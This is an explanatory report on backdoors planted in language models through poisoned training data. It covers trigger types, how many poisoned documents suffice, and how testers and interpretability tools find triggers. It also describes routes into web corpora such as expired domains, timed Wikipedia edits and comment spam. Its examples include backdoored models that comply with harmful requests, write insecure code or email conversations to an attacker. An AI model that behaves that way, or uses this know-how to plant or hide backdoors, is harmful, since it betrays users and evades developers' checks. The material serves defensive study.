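# Planted backdoors in language models: how web text can carry them into training, and how to find and remove them

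## What a planted backdoor is and where it can enter training

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model misbehave when a particular condition, called the trigger, appears in its input and behave normally otherwise. The misbehaviour the attacker wants is called the payload. One way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means placing text in a model's training data to change what the model learns. Developers take most of that data from the public web, where nearly anyone can publish, so a person who trains a model or adopts someone else's has reason to wonder whether a stranger's text planted a backdoor in it.

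In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) built a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They took ordinary English documents, inserted a fixed phrase of three Latin words at a random point in each, and replaced the next 300 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a German translation. Then they mixed these documents into the training data of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A model trained on such documents learns to continue an English paragraph in German, the payload, only after it sees the phrase, the trigger.

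They chose a switch of language as the payload partly because a program can detect it and it shows up early in training. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is visible only after later training has taught the model to refuse them. An attacker would choose something worse than a language switch, such as insecure code or a command that runs on the user's machine. The rule has the same form in each case, though a harder payload may take more poisoned data to teach.

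### From street signs to text

Planted backdoors predate today's language models. Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026), in *You Are the Trigger*, trace them to a 2013 paper by Geigel, who hid a Trojan in a neural network. Two papers on image classifiers then set the pattern for later work. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a classifier that read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a sticker, and that lost less than 1% of its accuracy on clean images. They assumed the attacker was a contractor who trained the model and could alter anything in the process. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, assumed a much weaker attacker, who knows neither the model nor its training data and can only add a few samples. About 50 poisoned photographs among some 600,000 gave a success rate above 90% against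 a face recognition system. In one version, the trigger was a pair of reading glasses, and the system identified different people wearing them as the same target person.

Dai and Chen (2019), in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, applied the attack to text. With poisoned samples equal to 1% of the training reviews, adding a bland sentence about having seen a film last weekend made a classifier label negative reviews as positive about 95% of the time. Attacks on general-purpose language models came later. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first test of poisoning during pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from web text. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

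### How web text becomes an assistant

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a good example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) started with 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters removed spam, adult sites, non-English pages, and pages that were too short, too long or too repetitive, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. According to *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses the finished corpus, 76% of it is Common Crawl text. Most of the rest is academic PDFs (14%) and code from public repositories (7%), which outsiders can also publish.

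Pretraining teaches the model to predict each token in this text from the ones before it. After each batch, the training program adjusts the parameters to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. The procedure doesn't distinguish trustworthy documents from suspect ones, so a poisoned page that survives the filters shapes the model in the same way as an encyclopedia article. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

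Many developers now add a shorter stage, called midtraining, on selected material. Olmo 3's midtraining covered 100 billion tokens, weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. Web text enters again here, as 22% of the mix is Common Crawl pages that scored well for quality and another 6% is question-and-answer material that the developers generated from Reddit. A further stage trains the model on long documents.

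A pretrained model can continue a text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant or an agent (a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands). In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example conversations. In preference training, it is given a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and learns to favour the better one. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Post-training uses far less data than pretraining. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens of post-training against 5.93 trillion of pretraining, which is less than 1%.

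### Who can influence the data

Pretraining is the stage most open to outsiders. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, describe post-training data, by contrast, as usually private and safe. That is true of large laboratories but less so of everyone else. Hu, Hu and colleagues took their own fine-tuning data from public collections, as many people who adapt an open model would. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, list public datasets, crowdsourced annotations and text generated by other models among the ways a backdoor can enter training. Souly and colleagues add that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning examples, but they note that how practical this would be is less well studied.

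Attackers can also exploit preference training when a developer trains on users' votes. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single ordinary user can do this. The user prompts the model until, by chance, it gives the answer the user wants to spread, and then upvotes that answer. Once the developer trains on the votes, the model changes for everyone who uses it. The method taught the model invented facts and made it more likely to write insecure code.

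Reinforcement learning doesn't use example answers, so an attacker has to tamper with the prompts or the rewards. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026), 200 poisoned samples were enough to plant a backdoor this way, regardless of the dataset's size. A backdoor can also enter through records of an agent at work, which developers often collect and train on. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) describes an attacker who poisons the agent's environment without access to the training pipeline.

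Reinforcement learning can also strengthen a backdoor when its own data are clean, so clean data in the last stage of training are weak evidence that earlier stages were clean. Lai and colleagues first used poisoned fine-tuning examples to teach two models to send questions to a server the attacker controlled. After fine-tuning, the models did so on at most 0.2% of prompts, few enough to miss. But the server returned correct answers, which reinforcement learning rewarded, and by the end of that stage the rate had risen to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training. The attack needs a training environment that allows outbound network traffic, and it failed when the fine-tuning data contained less poison.

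The hardest of these attackers to rule out is the one with the least access, an outsider who can publish text on the web but sees neither the model nor its training code. Hu and colleagues assume this attacker can add documents of any content, up to 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, but doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, the training settings or the format in which the finished assistant will receive its messages. The attacker can still guess at some of the data, since public datasets give a fair idea of what a developer is likely to use.

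Researchers studying this attacker usually give it a large advantage by putting the poison straight into the training corpus. Their results therefore describe what happens to poison that has already got past the crawler and the filters. However, Souly and colleagues point out that the attacker has to commit to the poison first, which favours the defender, who can then inspect both the data and the trained model at leisure.

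### What a backdoor is not

A prompt injection is text that misleads a model when the model reads it, such as a web page with instructions for an agent to ignore its user and send off a file. It works only while the page is in the model's context. A backdoor's instruction is stored in the model's parameters, and the text that triggers it can be meaningless. The two can look alike from outside. Hu and colleagues placed a string of rare characters inside a ticket excerpt or a log fragment and attached it to a routine request, much as an injection would arrive. Poisoned models sometimes responded with the attacker's command, but unpoisoned models given the same text never did, because the string contains no instruction.

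Models also write insecure code that nobody planted, because they learned from programmers who wrote it. In an experiment by Lai and colleagues, a control model trained without poisoned data produced code with a shell-injection flaw, which lets an outsider's input run as a command, on 2% of test prompts. One insecure suggestion is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. A backdoor that plants insecure code makes the model write it more often on prompts that contain the trigger than on matched prompts without it. Ordinary flaws may also vary with context (a model could easily write worse code in one language than in another), so a careful test includes running the same prompts through an unpoisoned model.

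Malware in the model file is a separate threat from a backdoor. A model consists of parameters and the code that runs them, as Microsoft explained when it released research on backdoor detection in February 2026. An attacker who tampers with the code, or hides some in the file, can take over a machine that merely loads the model. Malware scanners are the first defence against this, but they can't detect a backdoor, which exists only as a pattern in the model's numerical parameters. Tampering with the file also requires access to it, which an outsider who can only publish a web page doesn't have.

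### How researchers measure one

Two common measures of an attack's size are the poison count, which is the number of poisoned documents in the training data, and the poison rate, which is their share of all documents or tokens. They can give very different impressions of the same attack. The 50 photographs that Chen and colleagues used made up less than 0.01% of the training data. Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were similarly effective across models of very different sizes, even though the poison rates differed more than twentyfold.

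Attack success rate is the share of triggered test prompts on which the model produces the payload. It can mislead on its own: if the payload is a switch to German, a model that answered everything in German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free prompts on which the model behaves normally, here by staying in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a phrase similar but not identical to the trigger. An attacker wants all three to be high, because somebody may accidentally discover a backdoor that similar phrases also activate.

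It is less clear how precise backdoors are in practice. In the German experiment, poisoning left clean accuracy intact and lowered near-trigger accuracy somewhat, but further training on clean text quickly restored near-trigger accuracy. Microsoft found its backdoors much less precise. Fragments of the trigger often activated them, and in some models a single token was enough. This may be partly because Microsoft tested backdoors inserted by fine-tuning, while the German one was inserted during pretraining and followed by training on clean text.

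Some payloads, such as gibberish, are hard to judge with a yes or no. For gibberish, Souly and colleagues measure perplexity, which expresses a model's uncertainty at each step as roughly the number of equally likely tokens it would be choosing among. Sensible text has low perplexity. They count an attack as successful when adding the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50.

The last measure exists because language models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may yield the payload on one try and not on the next. Pass@k is the share of prompts on which at least one of k sampled answers contains the payload. Suppose every answer contains it with the same probability p, independently of the others. All k answers then miss with probability (1 − p)^k, so

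$$\text{Pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p at 10%, two answers give 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. More answers raise it quickly:

| Chance per answer | 1 answer | 10 answers | 32 answers | 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 28% | 63% |
| 2% | 2% | 18% | 48% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Hu and colleagues report Pass@32 as their main figure because a deployed agent meets the trigger over many turns and many users, while the attacker needs only one success. Their results also show where the formula fails. For their largest model, with the rare string as trigger, Pass@1 after reinforcement learning was 1.8% and Pass@32 was 10.5%. A constant 1.8% chance per try would have given a Pass@32 of 44%. The payloads must therefore be concentrated in some of the prompts. If about a tenth of the prompts produce the payload one time in six, and the rest almost never do, the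 results roughly match both figures. For a given average, such unevenness always lowers Pass@k, so extrapolating from a single-try rate tends to overstate the danger of repeated tries.

The same arithmetic applies to a defender's tests. If a payload appears in 2% of answers to prompts containing the trigger, a defender who knows the trigger needs about 150 samples for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once. On prompts without the trigger, the poisoned models of Hu and colleagues produced the payload in at most 0.06% of samples.

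## Work out which conditions could trigger a backdoor

A defender who knows the trigger can test for the payload directly. Someone who downloads a model, or trains one on web text, doesn't know the trigger, so they can only run prompts and hope that some meet its condition. Their chance of success depends on the kind of condition the attacker chose.

The most important difference is who supplies the trigger. *ConfGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors, distinguishes backdoors that the attacker triggers from those that users trigger by typing common words. An attacker who must supply the trigger needs a way to get text to the deployed model, such as a chatbot account or a web page that an agent will read. If users supply it, the attacker needs no access after training. But testers also tend to trigger a backdoor that users trigger often, so the attacker has to balance affecting more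 users against keeping the backdoor hidden.

| Trigger | Must the attacker insert it at use? | How often would it fire by accident? | Would ordinary tests meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | Yes | Almost never | No |
| Ordinary string | No | As often as the string occurs | Only if the string is common in the tests |
| Topic or other meaning | No | Whenever the subject comes up, and sometimes on near misses | Only if the tests cover the subject |
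| Date or recent event | No | Constantly, once the date has passed | Not before the date, unless testers fake it |
| Writing style or syntax | Yes, if the style is unusual | Rarely for biblical prose, often for informal writing | Only if the style is common |
| Several parts together | Depends on the parts | Rarely, unless one part is enough | Rarely |
| A person's voice | No | Sometimes, on similar voices | Only with recordings of that person |
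| Input length | No | Whenever an input reaches the length | Only if the tests include that length |

### Exact strings

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a worked example in which a small model learns to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. Some of the training examples begin with an odd two-word phrase, and in those the answer agrees with the user. After training, the phrase makes the model accept wrong suggestions almost every time, while its accuracy without the phrase stays at about 88%.

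Pretraining can also plant such a string. The developers of Gaperon-8B, an English and French model with 8 billion parameters, put a three-word Latin trigger in its pretraining data as a harmless test case. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, found that the trigger switched the output from English to French on 98.9% of prompts. The pretraining data of Apertus, another open model family, included 50 conversations, repeated twice, that were meant to make the model reply in German to a trigger. But Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, got no reliable response to that trigger in early tests, and suspect that 50 conversations were too few.

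If the trigger is a rare string, nobody will type it by accident, so testers won't find it unless they already suspect the exact words. For the same reason, the attacker has to get the string into the model's input, for instance by putting it in a support ticket.

If the trigger is an ordinary string, such as the name of a software library or a file path, the attacker doesn't have to insert it, because it already occurs in the victim's work. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used the word "dormant" and trained the backdoor to respond when the word appeared in the model's own previous reply. With 5% of the fine-tuning examples poisoned, four models complied with 84% to 100% of harmful requests when the word was present and refused nearly all of them when it was absent. A filter on users' messages would not detect the trigger, because the model itself wrote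 the word in answer to an innocent question, such as one about volcanoes.

They chose "dormant" partly because it is uncommon. An everyday word would set off the backdoor so often that people would notice. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) proposes delaying the payload until some time after the trigger appears, so that even a common word can be the trigger. The design depends on a lasting record of how often the trigger has appeared, which planted web text alone is unlikely to give a model.

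### Meaning, dates and style

A semantic trigger has no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained four backdoors with such triggers into a 7-billion-parameter model. One responds to an obsessive tone about Harry Potter, but not to the topic alone. Another makes the model adopt a romantic tone when the user reveals acute emotional distress. A third activates only when the user both claims a federal job and asks for a policy position.

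Teaching a model conditions this narrow required near misses as well as triggered examples. A near miss might be an ordinary question about Harry Potter with an ordinary answer. Triggered examples made up about 5% of the training data. A web attacker could plausibly publish near misses too, and they would look harmless because their content is harmless.

Haselhorst and colleagues also measured how far each prompt moved a model's internal activity from that of a clean model trained to imitate it. Prompts that met the Harry Potter condition were 204 standard deviations above the normal level, and near misses were fewer than 4. For the federal employee asking about policy, the figures were 7 and nearly 4, so that model seems to distinguish its trigger from near misses much less sharply. This helps testers, who need only come close to the trigger. The figures measure how differently the model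 processes the prompts, though, not how often it produces the payload.

Date triggers defeat testing in a different way, because tests run before the date don't include the trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (Imu, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) surveys earlier attacks, including models that respond to a year stated in the prompt and a tool-using model whose malicious tool calls stay dormant until a set time. A model has no clock, so it must read the date or infer it. A tester can therefore write future dates into test prompts to try to activate the trigger early.

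Triggers based on recent events are harder to fake in testing. *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (Price, Panickssery and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned models to misbehave when they saw news headlines from after their training cutoff. This works because models can partly distinguish events they know about from later ones. A simple classifier reading a model's internal activity told past events from future ones with 90% accuracy. An attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger, because it appears in ordinary news after the cutoff. Someone who adopts a model a year after its cutoff can test for this kind of backdoor more easily than its developer could, because real headlines from that year are available.

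Planting this trigger through pretraining looks difficult, because training on a page about an event teaches the model about that event. The attacker would have to use invented events to teach a general rule about unfamiliar ones, and hope that the rule carried over to real events. An attacker who fine-tunes a finished model doesn't have this problem.

Style triggers depend on how a text is written. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers*, used a language model to rewrite ordinary text in six styles, including biblical, legal and informal. They imagine an attacker emailing a company a message that contains a few biblical-sounding sentences, which cause the company's email assistant to add the attacker's link to its summary. The biblical style triggered the payload at least 97.0% of the time on every model they fine-tuned,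 and the payload appeared on at most 2.5% of inputs without that style. At 2.5%, 200 ordinary prompts would produce about five payloads, which an attentive tester would notice.

The attacker in this study is the company that supplies the model and controls its training. It adds a term to the training objective that rewards the payload on triggered inputs and penalises it elsewhere. This raised success by around 30% on average, and by 83% for Shakespearean style on one model. Someone who can only publish text can't change the objective, so web poisoning would probably succeed less often.

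An attacker may prefer a rarely used writing style as the trigger to avoid accidental activation, as *AdvBDGen* (2024) points out. Sentence structure and mistakes can also be triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024) used grammatical errors to activate backdoors in search models, which rank documents rather than write answers. Users make the errors themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to alter their queries, but very common errors would expose the backdoor.

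### Several parts at once

A backdoor that requires two conditions together is less likely to be triggered by accident. Two unrelated words that each occur in 1% of prompts will appear together in about one prompt in 10,000. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) put one ordinary word in the instruction and another in the text to process. With 3% of the training data poisoned, LLaMA-7B, an early open model, produced the payload every time both words were in place, and false activations stayed below 2.06%.

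It is hard to teach a model to respond only when both words are present. If it sees only complete triggers, it may learn to respond to either word alone. Huang and colleagues therefore added examples that paired part of the trigger with a normal answer. A trigger with n parts has 2ⁿ − 2 incomplete combinations, which is only two for a pair of words. But the words can also appear in the wrong places, so the researchers used seven kinds of incomplete example. By default, they included as many examples of each kind as examples with the complete trigger. Much of the attacker's data therefore teaches the model not to respond to incomplete triggers.

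In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) designed a backdoor to require both a special word and a minimum input length, but at first the model responded to the word even in short inputs. They fixed this by adding more harmless examples just below the required length. If an attacker skips this step, a tester can find the backdoor with only one part of the trigger.

### Voice and length

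A trigger can be a speaker's voice rather than particular words. Krčo and colleagues planted a backdoor in the speech-recognition models Whisper-medium and Parakeet that activates when one particular person talks. To target the actor Judi Dench, they used two minutes of real recordings and added cloned speech to bring the total to twenty minutes. The backdoor worked on 90.2% of new clips of her speech in Whisper-medium and 97.0% in Parakeet, with false positive rates on other speakers of 1.7% and zero, respectively. Success rates for four other target speakers were lower, between 50% and 68% on Whisper-medium.

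The victim's voice triggers this backdoor, so nothing in the transcript shows why it fired. Whisper-medium never produced the payload on three standard speech benchmarks, so ordinary testing would have missed the backdoor. Similar voices can also trigger it. For one target, 10.9% of clips from the most similar-sounding speakers did. The backdoor was much less selective in two models that take audio directly, one of which produced the payload on 26% of the clips in one benchmark.

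Krčo and colleagues first trained each model to tell speakers apart. That step requires control of fine-tuning, so web text can't plant this speaker-based trigger. In a text-only model, the nearest equivalent is a person's name or account label in the prompt, which is an ordinary string.

Any language model can detect the length of its input, because it has to track each token's position to know the order of the words. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned four open models to give a chosen answer when the input was longer than a threshold, within a range of lengths, or exactly one length. The attack succeeded at least 96% of the time in every case. With a threshold trigger, 90 poisoned examples were enough for an average success rate of 91%.

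A backdoor triggered by length can activate without anyone intending it, because conversations get longer. In one simulation, the payload was a tool call that emailed the conversation to the attacker. It appeared in 1% of trials below 500 tokens, 37% between 500 and 700, and 78% above 700. One long chat might therefore reveal a backdoor that short test prompts would almost never reveal. The cutoff is also inexact. In another experiment, with a threshold of 64 tokens, the payload appeared on 15% of 60-token inputs and on all 67-token inputs. Wen and colleagues suggest testing similar prompts at controlled lengths and looking for abrupt changes in behaviour.

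Web text probably couldn't plant a length trigger during pretraining. In the experiments, 100 normal examples that met the condition cut the success of an exact-length trigger to 78%, though a threshold trigger still reached 95%. Pretraining data contain vast numbers of long documents that continue normally, and all of them would be counterexamples to the rule. The attacker also has to know roughly how the model will count tokens and format its input.

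### The chance that a test set contains the trigger

Suppose a fraction f of prompts meet a condition, and a tester draws n prompts at random from the same source. The probability that at least one of them meets the condition is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, by the same arithmetic as for Pass@k.

Zhang and colleagues counted words in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. "Dormant" appeared in 0.193% of English rounds, where a round is a message and its reply. If prompts contain the word equally often, the chance that at least one prompt in a test set of 1,000 contains it is 1 − 0.99807¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 85%. The other words in the table below come from the same count, and the last row is a hypothetical rarer condition.

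| Condition | Share of rounds | 100 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "python" | 3.9% | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| "dormant" | 0.19% | 18% | 85% | over 99.9% |
| "penguin" | 0.09% | 8% | 59% | over 99.9% |
| "axolotl" | 0.005% | 0.5% | 4.5% | 37% |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

For a 95% chance of including the condition, a tester needs about 3/f prompts. That is roughly 1,550 for "dormant" and 65,000 for "axolotl".

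A prompt that includes the trigger exposes the backdoor only if the model also produces the payload. If it does so in one triggered answer out of ten, the share of prompts that contain "dormant" and produce the payload falls to 0.0193%. The chance of seeing the payload in 1,000 prompts then drops from 85% to about 18%, and reaching a 95% chance takes around 15,500 prompts. Somebody must also recognise the payload, which is easy for a sudden switch to German and much harder for a subtle flaw in code.

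The source of the prompts matters as much as their number. In ChatAlpaca, another set of conversations, "dormant" appears in only 0.02% of rounds, so 1,000 prompts from there would have an 18% chance of including it. A company that tests on a public benchmark may miss a trigger that its own customers type every day. It is better to sample prompts from real use and write extra ones for conditions that random sampling rarely reaches, such as future dates and very long chats. Neither method helps when the trigger is a rare string, because f is then practically zero, and the only option that might work is to examine the model itself.

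### What happens inside the model

Gaperon-8B processes text in 32 layers. At each token it keeps a list of 4,096 numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to these numbers using two kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the numbers at each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the residual stream at the last token, so anything that affects the prediction must end up there.

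Kulumba and colleagues traced the Latin trigger through these components by activation patching. They ran the model on a prompt with the trigger, then on the same prompt with noise in place of the trigger, which brought the output back to English. Then they repeated the noisy run, restoring the activity of one component from the first run. If French came back, that component carried part of the signal. They measured this as

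$$\text{Recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}} \times 100\%$$

where LD is the average score the model gives to a set of typical French tokens minus the average for English ones, and "clean" means the run with the trigger intact.

The trigger's three words take up nine tokens. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather them into the residual stream at the last token. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together account for 20–25%. The heads seem to assemble each word first and then combine the words with little regard for their order. Four of the five other word orders still worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 70% of the time. Shuffling the nine tokens across word boundaries almost destroyed the trigger. (Some methods of scanning for unknown triggers look for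 unusual attention patterns.)

From there the signal travels to the last layer, where the MLP makes French output more likely and accounts for about 62% of the total effect. The signal is hard to detect along the way. Kulumba and colleagues trained a probe for each layer, a simple classifier that uses the residual stream to label text as French or English. The probes classified real French correctly at every layer, but they classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, and as French only at the end.

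This is probably because the model carries a signal like "the trigger has appeared" through those layers and converts it to "write French" only at the last step. A probe trained on ordinary French has not learned to detect the first signal. The signal is certainly present, because corrupting the residual stream at the last token in any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues also describe the signal as being at right angles to the model's normal representation of French. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they could not find a stable direction for French in layers 16 to 29 to compare it with.

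A monitor that checks for early internal signs of the payload may therefore detect nothing until the model is about to produce it. This finding comes from one trigger in one model, and the results for the German trigger in the same model were too noisy to interpret.

Length triggers also seem to work by preserving a signal through the model's layers. Wen and colleagues trained probes to tell long inputs from short ones. In a clean model, the probes became less accurate in later layers, as if the model were discarding information it no longer needed. In the backdoored model, they stayed perfectly accurate through the last layer. The backdoored model had learned to respond to the spacing between tokens' position numbers. When the researchers tripled that spacing without changing the text, inputs of 30 to 60 tokens always triggered a backdoor with a 90-token threshold.

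### Detecting a trigger and controlling it

If the trigger leaves a signal in the residual stream, a defender might hope to find that signal and delete it. Antoun and colleagues tested this on the 1B and 8B versions of Gaperon with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. For a list of activity values x, it computes

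$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_j h_j d_j$$

Each dⱼ is a fixed direction from the dictionary, called a feature, and hⱼ is its strength. On a given input, nearly all features have a strength of zero. The term b is the same for every input. Features are useful because they often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a language or a topic.

Antoun and colleagues tested whether each promising feature detected the trigger and whether it controlled the behaviour. To test detection, they compared the feature's activity on triggered prompts with its activity on translation requests and ordinary training text. Without the translation requests, a feature for French output would look like a trigger detector. To test control, they set the feature's strength to zero on triggered prompts and, in a separate test, added its direction to prompts without the trigger.

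In layer 15 of the 8B model, features from the attention heads, the MLP and the residual stream could all identify triggered prompts perfectly or almost perfectly, but only those from the residual stream gave much control over the model's output. In the best case, removing a set of them cut the French trigger's success rate from 82% to 3%, and adding one to clean prompts produced French 89% of the time. One attention feature identified the trigger perfectly, but removing it had no effect. It seems to respond to the trigger without helping to cause the backdoor behaviour.

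Suppressing a backdoor was also easier than triggering it. Removing features from the same layer could reduce the German trigger's success from 92% to zero, but adding them to clean prompts never produced German. This may be because the model had seen too little German in training for a single feature to produce it. In the last layer, removing the features most associated with the French trigger had no effect, probably because earlier layers had already determined that the output would be French.

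Most of these results come from autoencoders trained on data in which about 1% of examples contained the trigger. A defender usually has no such examples. When Antoun and colleagues trained autoencoders on data without the trigger, they found features that switched clean prompts to French 91% of the time and to German 93%, but these features controlled language in general. The same autoencoders preserved so little of the trigger's own signal that replacing the model's activations with their reconstructions reduced the French trigger's success rate to 16% and the German one's to zero, even with no features removed.

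## Estimate whether planted web text reaches the training data

Planted web text can create a backdoor only if it reaches the training data. The person who plants it controls only its publication. A crawler then has to find the page and store a copy, an extraction program has to keep the planted passage when it converts the page to plain text, and the developer's filters have to accept the result. Most web text is lost at one of these steps, including more than 96% of the pages collected for Olmo 3.

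### Why planted text can lie unread

Common Crawl releases a new archive of roughly 2 billion items each month, but it can take a long time to collect much of a particular site. One example is Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes Russian propaganda in bulk. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, reports that the network's English-language site has been adding pages since 2023. Common Crawl held only 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

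Planted text may enter training months or years after it was archived, because developers build training sets from old archives. The archived copy remains even if the author deletes or corrects the live page, so checking the page today is a poor way to learn what a model was trained on.

### Expired domains and timed Wikipedia edits

An attacker who knows which pages a dataset uses can target those pages instead of relying on a crawler to find their own. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to do this.

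One attack relies on expired domain names. Many image datasets are only lists of links with captions, and each user downloads the images from the original sites. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different images at the old links. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two lists of about 400 million and 750 million images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M (some 200,000 images) and 0.10% of COYO-700M (some 750,000). COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it came out, because compiling it had taken nearly a year and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

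To see whether anyone still downloaded these lists, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of ten datasets and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already poisoned the datasets this way and found none. One domain in one dataset had a new owner and was serving different images, but these were just advertisements.

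This attack matters less for models that learn only from text. A text corpus such as FineWeb, a public collection of filtered Common Crawl pages, stores the page text itself, so buying a domain after the crawl doesn't change the corpus. An attacker could buy a domain before the crawler's next visit, but the new text would have to pass the same filters as any other page.

The other method is a timed edit to Wikipedia. Editors undo much vandalism within minutes, but developers train on periodic snapshots, and a bad edit that is live when the snapshot program reaches the article stays in that snapshot even if editors later revert it. The program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, and Wikimedia published its starting time. Carlini and colleagues could therefore predict when it would reach an article by adding the delay observed in the previous snapshot to the new starting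 time. They conservatively estimated that these predictions would be off by about an hour on average, and about 32% of reversions took longer than that.

An attacker has to edit a Wikipedia article late enough that editors don't have time to undo the change before the snapshot, but early enough for the snapshot to include it. Carlini and colleagues estimated that with the best timing, 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the English snapshot. In other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They based these estimates on public edit records and did not change any articles.

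If 6.5% of malicious edits end up in the English Wikipedia snapshot, an attacker would need to make about 3,800 edits within roughly a day to get 250 poisoned articles into it. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor. Carlini and colleagues expect that IP address bans and limits on editing speed would keep an attack below its full theoretical scale. A smaller attack on articles with little activity, or on a language with few moderators, seems more plausible.

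Maintainers have fixed some of these weaknesses. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the maintainers of six image datasets began publishing cryptographic hashes, which are fingerprints that change if any byte of the image changes, and the most popular download tool gained an option to check them. The check also rejects images that websites have resized or re-encoded for harmless reasons. Of 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

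For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed taking snapshots of the articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back while trusted editors undo bad edits. Extending review from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism editors catch from 50% to 90%. In January 2026 Wikimedia stopped its mid-month snapshots and published a new export system, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026). Fewer snapshots give an attacker fewer opportunities, but timed edits may still work, because the standard file of current articles still comes from the old system and the change included neither proposed defence.

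### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Olmo 3's corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines a much wider route into training data, the comment sections of ordinary websites. The attacker in the study uses software to post comments across the web without knowing which pages a developer will crawl.

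They estimated the chance of success in three steps. First, they sampled 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. Next, they replaced the existing comments in the stored pages with short questions and answers, averaging 37.5 words, and ran the text extractor used for Olmo 3. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Finally, they applied Olmo 3's filters, which 5.5% of the remaining pages passed. Multiplying the three shares gives the chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the corpus:

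$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

The success rate is 0.13%, or about one page in 750. To get n documents into the corpus at a success rate of p, an attacker has to attempt n/p pages, so 250 documents require 250/0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages. The table tracks those pages through each step and lists the filters separately.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left out of 190,000 |
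|---|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% | 6,460 |
| The extractor keeps the planted comment | 71.9% | 4,640 |
| The page passes basic rules, such as limits on length and repetition | 28.8% | 1,340 |
| The page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 540 |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 250 |

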